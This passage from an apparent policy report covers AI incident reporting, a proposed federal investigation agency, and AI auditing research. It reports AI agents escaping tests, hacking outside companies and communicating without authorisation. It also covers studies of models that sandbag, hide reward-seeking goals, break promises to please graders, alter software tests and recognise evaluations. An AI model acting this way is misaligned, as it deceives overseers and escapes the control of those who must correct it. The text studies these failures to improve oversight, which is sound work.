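5. specify which records developers must keep
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reporting near misses would probably add the most information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) already counts them as incidents. If agents escaped from tests ten times a year and one escape in 200 did serious damage, a law covering only serious damage would produce one report every 20 years. A law that also covered near misses would produce ten a year. Deciding what could have caused harm is difficult, because a loose definition would bring in many trivial reports and a strict one would repeat California's problem.

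The July incident supports several of the other recommendations. It happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to discover that the attackers were its own agents. The METR team did not get exact times for most of the agents' actions and had to reconstruct them.

Some evidence suggests that sharing lessons works. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier (Fortune, 2026). Nobody outside Anthropic had forced it to look, so voluntary disclosure deserves some credit, but the discovery depended on OpenAI's decision to go public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use it.

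Legal protection is the proposal that needs the most care. If it covered a company's conduct as well as its report, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting an incident quickly. The rule for air accidents is a better model because it protects the board's report but leaves the underlying facts available to the courts.

### A federal investigation agency

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a body like the NTSB for serious AI incidents. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. To reassure developers, they would have it open investigations only after defined triggers, limit each one to the incident, protect some confidential information and avoid duplicate inquiries.

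Such an agency would fix the main weakness of the METR investigation, which was that OpenAI could choose the questions. But it would not guarantee that anyone acted on the answers, as the NTSB's experience with Congress shows.

Members of Congress have proposed several related bills:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.
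- The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, as Lawfare reports.
- A bipartisan bill reported in November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

A review board comes closest to what Arnold and Llerena want, but progress in Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require incident reports and outside audits. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. OpenAI now supports clear national rules on incident reporting and independent assessment.

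### Objections

Critics worry that incident reports will be used as evidence in lawsuits against the companies that write them. Thierer, an analyst, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that reporting rules could lead to litigation and sometimes produce little useful information. He would limit them to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. Jeanmarie, of the nonprofit Future Society, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably. A record of prompt reports would help a careful company do that, but it would help a careless one much less.

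Trade secrets limit what a post-mortem can publish. The METR team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim in the public version. A public agency could read everything and keep some of it confidential, which would protect the company, but other developers would learn less than from full publication.

Investigations also cost money. The NTSB spends the vast majority of its budget on staff, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, and an AI agency would have to recruit from companies that pay very well. In six days, the METR team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping costs down by asking for a short notice first and a full report later, and by letting companies report less urgent matters periodically.

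Finally, one incident may be a poor guide to the next. The agents in July had reduced safeguards, unusually large amounts of computing power for reasoning, and some tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the 22 per cent that none of its models had ever solved. This is good evidence that very hard tasks contributed to the misbehaviour, but agents without such tasks may misbehave for other reasons.

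The METR team studied only the agents that had joined in the unauthorised communication, roughly 1,200 out of tens of thousands, so it could not say what distinguished them from the rest. A follow-up investigation could compare the two groups if OpenAI has kept the records of the agents that did not take part.

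## Red teams, known-answer tests and natural experiments in AI safety

AI researchers can copy a model, change one thing about the copy and give both versions the same task. This lets them observe some counterfactuals that older fields have to estimate, since an economist, for example, can't rerun the 1970s with different interest rates. But comparing the two versions shows only what another version of the model would have done, not how users, rival companies or governments would have reacted to it. Retraining a large model is also expensive, so developers can't repeat every comparison they would like to.

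### Searching for planted faults

Because AI models can be copied, researchers can run known-answer tests, in which they know the true answer and the participants do not. For example, they can hide a fault in a copy of a model and see whether auditors find it. In an ordinary audit that finds nothing, nobody knows whether the auditors missed a fault or there was none to find.

Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). People can take the test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator succeeded on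 the same test in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas, and the success rate rose to 42 per cent when researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

Anthropic later tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher had two hours to judge them with the help of an automated auditor, and classified all five correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 32 attempts. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations.

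These saboteurs made no effort to hide, and auditors did much worse against models built to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which deliberately scored below their ability on some tests. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models to full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so it works better as a remedy than as a way to identify which models are underperforming.

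Neither exercise gives a reliable detection rate, with five models and one group of auditors each. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right, a generous standard.

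Its success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Across all the tools, it averaged 51 per cent on the easiest kind of model and 22 per cent on the hardest. The best tool raised its overall success rate from 36 to 58 per cent, but no tool added more than about two percentage points on the hardest models. A company that chose its tools by testing them only on the easy models would trust them too much.

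### Conflicting beliefs about graders and users

Copies can also help show why a model behaves well. Developers often train a model by having an automated grader score its work. The model may learn to do what users want, or to do whatever earns a high score. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

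gap = share using single marks when the grader prefers them − share using single marks when users prefer them

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows users. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

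They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. The invented documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the job and company leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

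| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They made it honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, even though it had also read that the company's leaders wanted the job finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected to earn a high score.

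The evidence comes from a single training run, and the finding may not hold for models that have had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the model was indifferent to the grader or had failed to learn what the documents said.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

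A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. An AI investigator could often work out the purpose from changes in a model's internal activity, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many purposes and would probably leave much weaker traces.

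Planted faults may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without writing out a plan that auditors might read. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might reveal its plan in writing, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods. The success rate on planted faults could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones.

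Researchers can narrow this gap by using faults that nobody specified in advance. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing software tests, without checking how they passed. The models learned to cheat by altering the tests. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in the unmodified model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

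Developers could also keep models whose faults they discovered only after release, such as the sycophantic version of ChatGPT from April 2025. They could mix these with unaffected versions, remove the labels and ask auditors to pick out the faulty ones. The faults would be natural, but the test would still leave out any that nobody has noticed.

### What a clean red-team result means

Critics complain that "red team" covers incompatible practices in AI, and the exercises above support that complaint. At the UK AI Security Institute, the red team built the faulty models and tried to mislead the auditors. At Anthropic, an automated red-teaming agent called Petri does part of the auditing by inventing situations and recording how a model responds. Other red teams are experts who check whether a model will help with something dangerous. A company that says it has red-teamed a model therefore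 tells readers little unless it also says who did the work, what they looked for, and how much access and time they had.

One example proves that a fault exists, and repeated trials can measure how often it appears under the conditions tested. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose a red team runs 2,100 test conversations and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the same rule of thumb applied to the years without nuclear war, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,100, or one in 700. At that rate, a model that holds a million conversations a day would misbehave in about 1,400 of them. Even this calculation assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, which they rarely are.

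A red team also tends to find the kinds of fault it looks for. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator the results of Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. The investigator became better at recognising models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without Petri. But it became worse at recognising models that withheld information to protect animals, and its score fell from 60 to 37. Reading Petri's results had led it to ask fewer questions of its own.

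When a company tests its own model, it decides what to look for and what to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for independent auditors with access to a model's internals, its training, company records and staff. They think publishing more would not be enough, because some details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. They want auditors to examine how a company makes decisions as well as how its models behave, and findings to expire when a system changes significantly.

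Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. They say the most advanced companies should soon reach the second, where auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

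Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they may benefit from more auditing. The authors also acknowledge that an auditor paid by the company it audits may go easy on it, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. These are reasons to design the system carefully, but they don't weaken the argument that outsiders can't check a company's claims from material the company has selected.

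### When a model recognises the test

An auditor learns from a test only if safe and dangerous models would respond differently. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes the test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one 40 per cent. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4 per cent. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 90 per cent of the time and always passes when it does, but still passes only 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Its overall pass rate rises to 94 per cent, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 9.5 per cent.

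Running more similar tests would add little, because the model would recognise most of them too. This is a form of reactivity, like the problem Lucas found in economic models. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and then chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

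Auditors can make their tests look more like real work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from everyday use. Their measure of how well audit conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the less realistic audits had not missed much cheating of this kind. This is mildly reassuring about the tested models, but a more capable model might notice differences that they did not.

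Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing a model's beliefs during training, so that the test itself contains no suspicious statement about the grader. They warn that future models may recognise that their beliefs have been altered. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* raises the remaining question of how developers could become comfortable releasing a model that can do great harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory.

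### Faster in theory, slower in practice

AI safety also depends on how well people work with AI tools, and people can misjudge this badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

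The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted a larger saving than the programmers had.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4 per cent faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was larger, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were reluctant to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. So the slowdown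 measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to measure effects directly.

The same caution applies to METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, in which the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR's best guess is that this was because they knew about the earlier trial (METR, 2026).

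A safety team could copy the design of the first trial by planting known faults in a sample of code, letting reviewers use an AI assistant on a randomly chosen half, and comparing how many faults they find with and without it. Like the trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with British intelligence analysts, this would test a method that people might otherwise adopt because it seems sensible.

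### Accidents, withdrawals and staggered releases

Natural experiments could measure the effects of changes that no company would agree to randomise. Few published safety studies seem to use them, although opportunities to do so are common.

OpenAI created a natural experiment by accident when, while training several models, it let some graders read the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A model whose score depends on its reasoning might learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI checked how well an observer could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning and found little change over the affected stages of training. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant for comparison and saw no effect.

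OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outsiders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agreed with the findings and judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the accident had caused. The remaining worry concerned rare events. The graders involved in the accident had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and lost marks for it. That would be only 15 in every million attempts, but the training was so extensive that the model might still learn to stop writing such things, possibly without any change in OpenAI's general measure.

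The reviewer put the chance of something like this at about 3 per cent. To refine that estimate, outsiders would need to know how much training the model had received, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. An auditor with confidential access could use that figure without publishing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic, which give researchers a second set of affected models to study.

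Changes to released products are harder to interpret, because companies often make several at once. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of people whose mental health suffered after they used chatbots. It noted that in April 2025 OpenAI released its sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations. If reports of delusions rose that spring, researchers could not tell whether one of these changes was responsible or more people were using chatbots. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched user reviews of the Character AI app to the version in use when they were written, but people who write reviews are not typical users.

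Studies of other outcomes have had cleaner comparisons. The petition website Change.org gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects. An American export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026, leaving the weaker Opus 4.8 as the best substitute. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used this sudden withdrawal, comparing how often projects accepted code from Fable 5 users and from programmers who had never used it.

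The same withdrawal could support a safety study. Researchers would ask companies for records of automated coding jobs from May to July 2026. One group would have used Fable 5 and switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension, and the other would have used Opus 4.8 throughout. Reviewers who did not know the date or the model would count unauthorised actions, such as deleting files the job did not involve. If these fell from 6 to 4 per 1,000 jobs in the first group and rose from 3 to 3.5 in the second, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be −2 − 0.5, or 2.5 fewer unauthorised actions per 1,000 jobs.

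If Fable 5 was the cause, the rate in the first group should have risen again in July. Companies may have given the weaker model easier work, so the study should use only jobs that ran unchanged on a fixed schedule. It would need about 20,000 jobs from each group in each period to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, and more if a few companies supplied most of the jobs. The common event might also be a poor guide to the rare one, as with car thefts in Buenos Aires, because a model that deletes fewer files is not necessarily less likely to attempt something catastrophic.

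### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Governments have also begun to rehearse AI emergencies. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to practise responding to a security incident involving AI. It held a second exercise that September and drew on both for a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

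The playbook is a real change, but it isn't evidence that anyone would respond better in an emergency. Like a war game, an exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not how people would behave under real pressure. Organisers could learn more by making part of the exercise a known-answer test. They could split the evidence of a fictional breach among several companies, give the playbook to a random half of the groups, and measure how long each group takes to work out whose AI agents were responsible, as OpenAI had to do after the Hugging Face breach.
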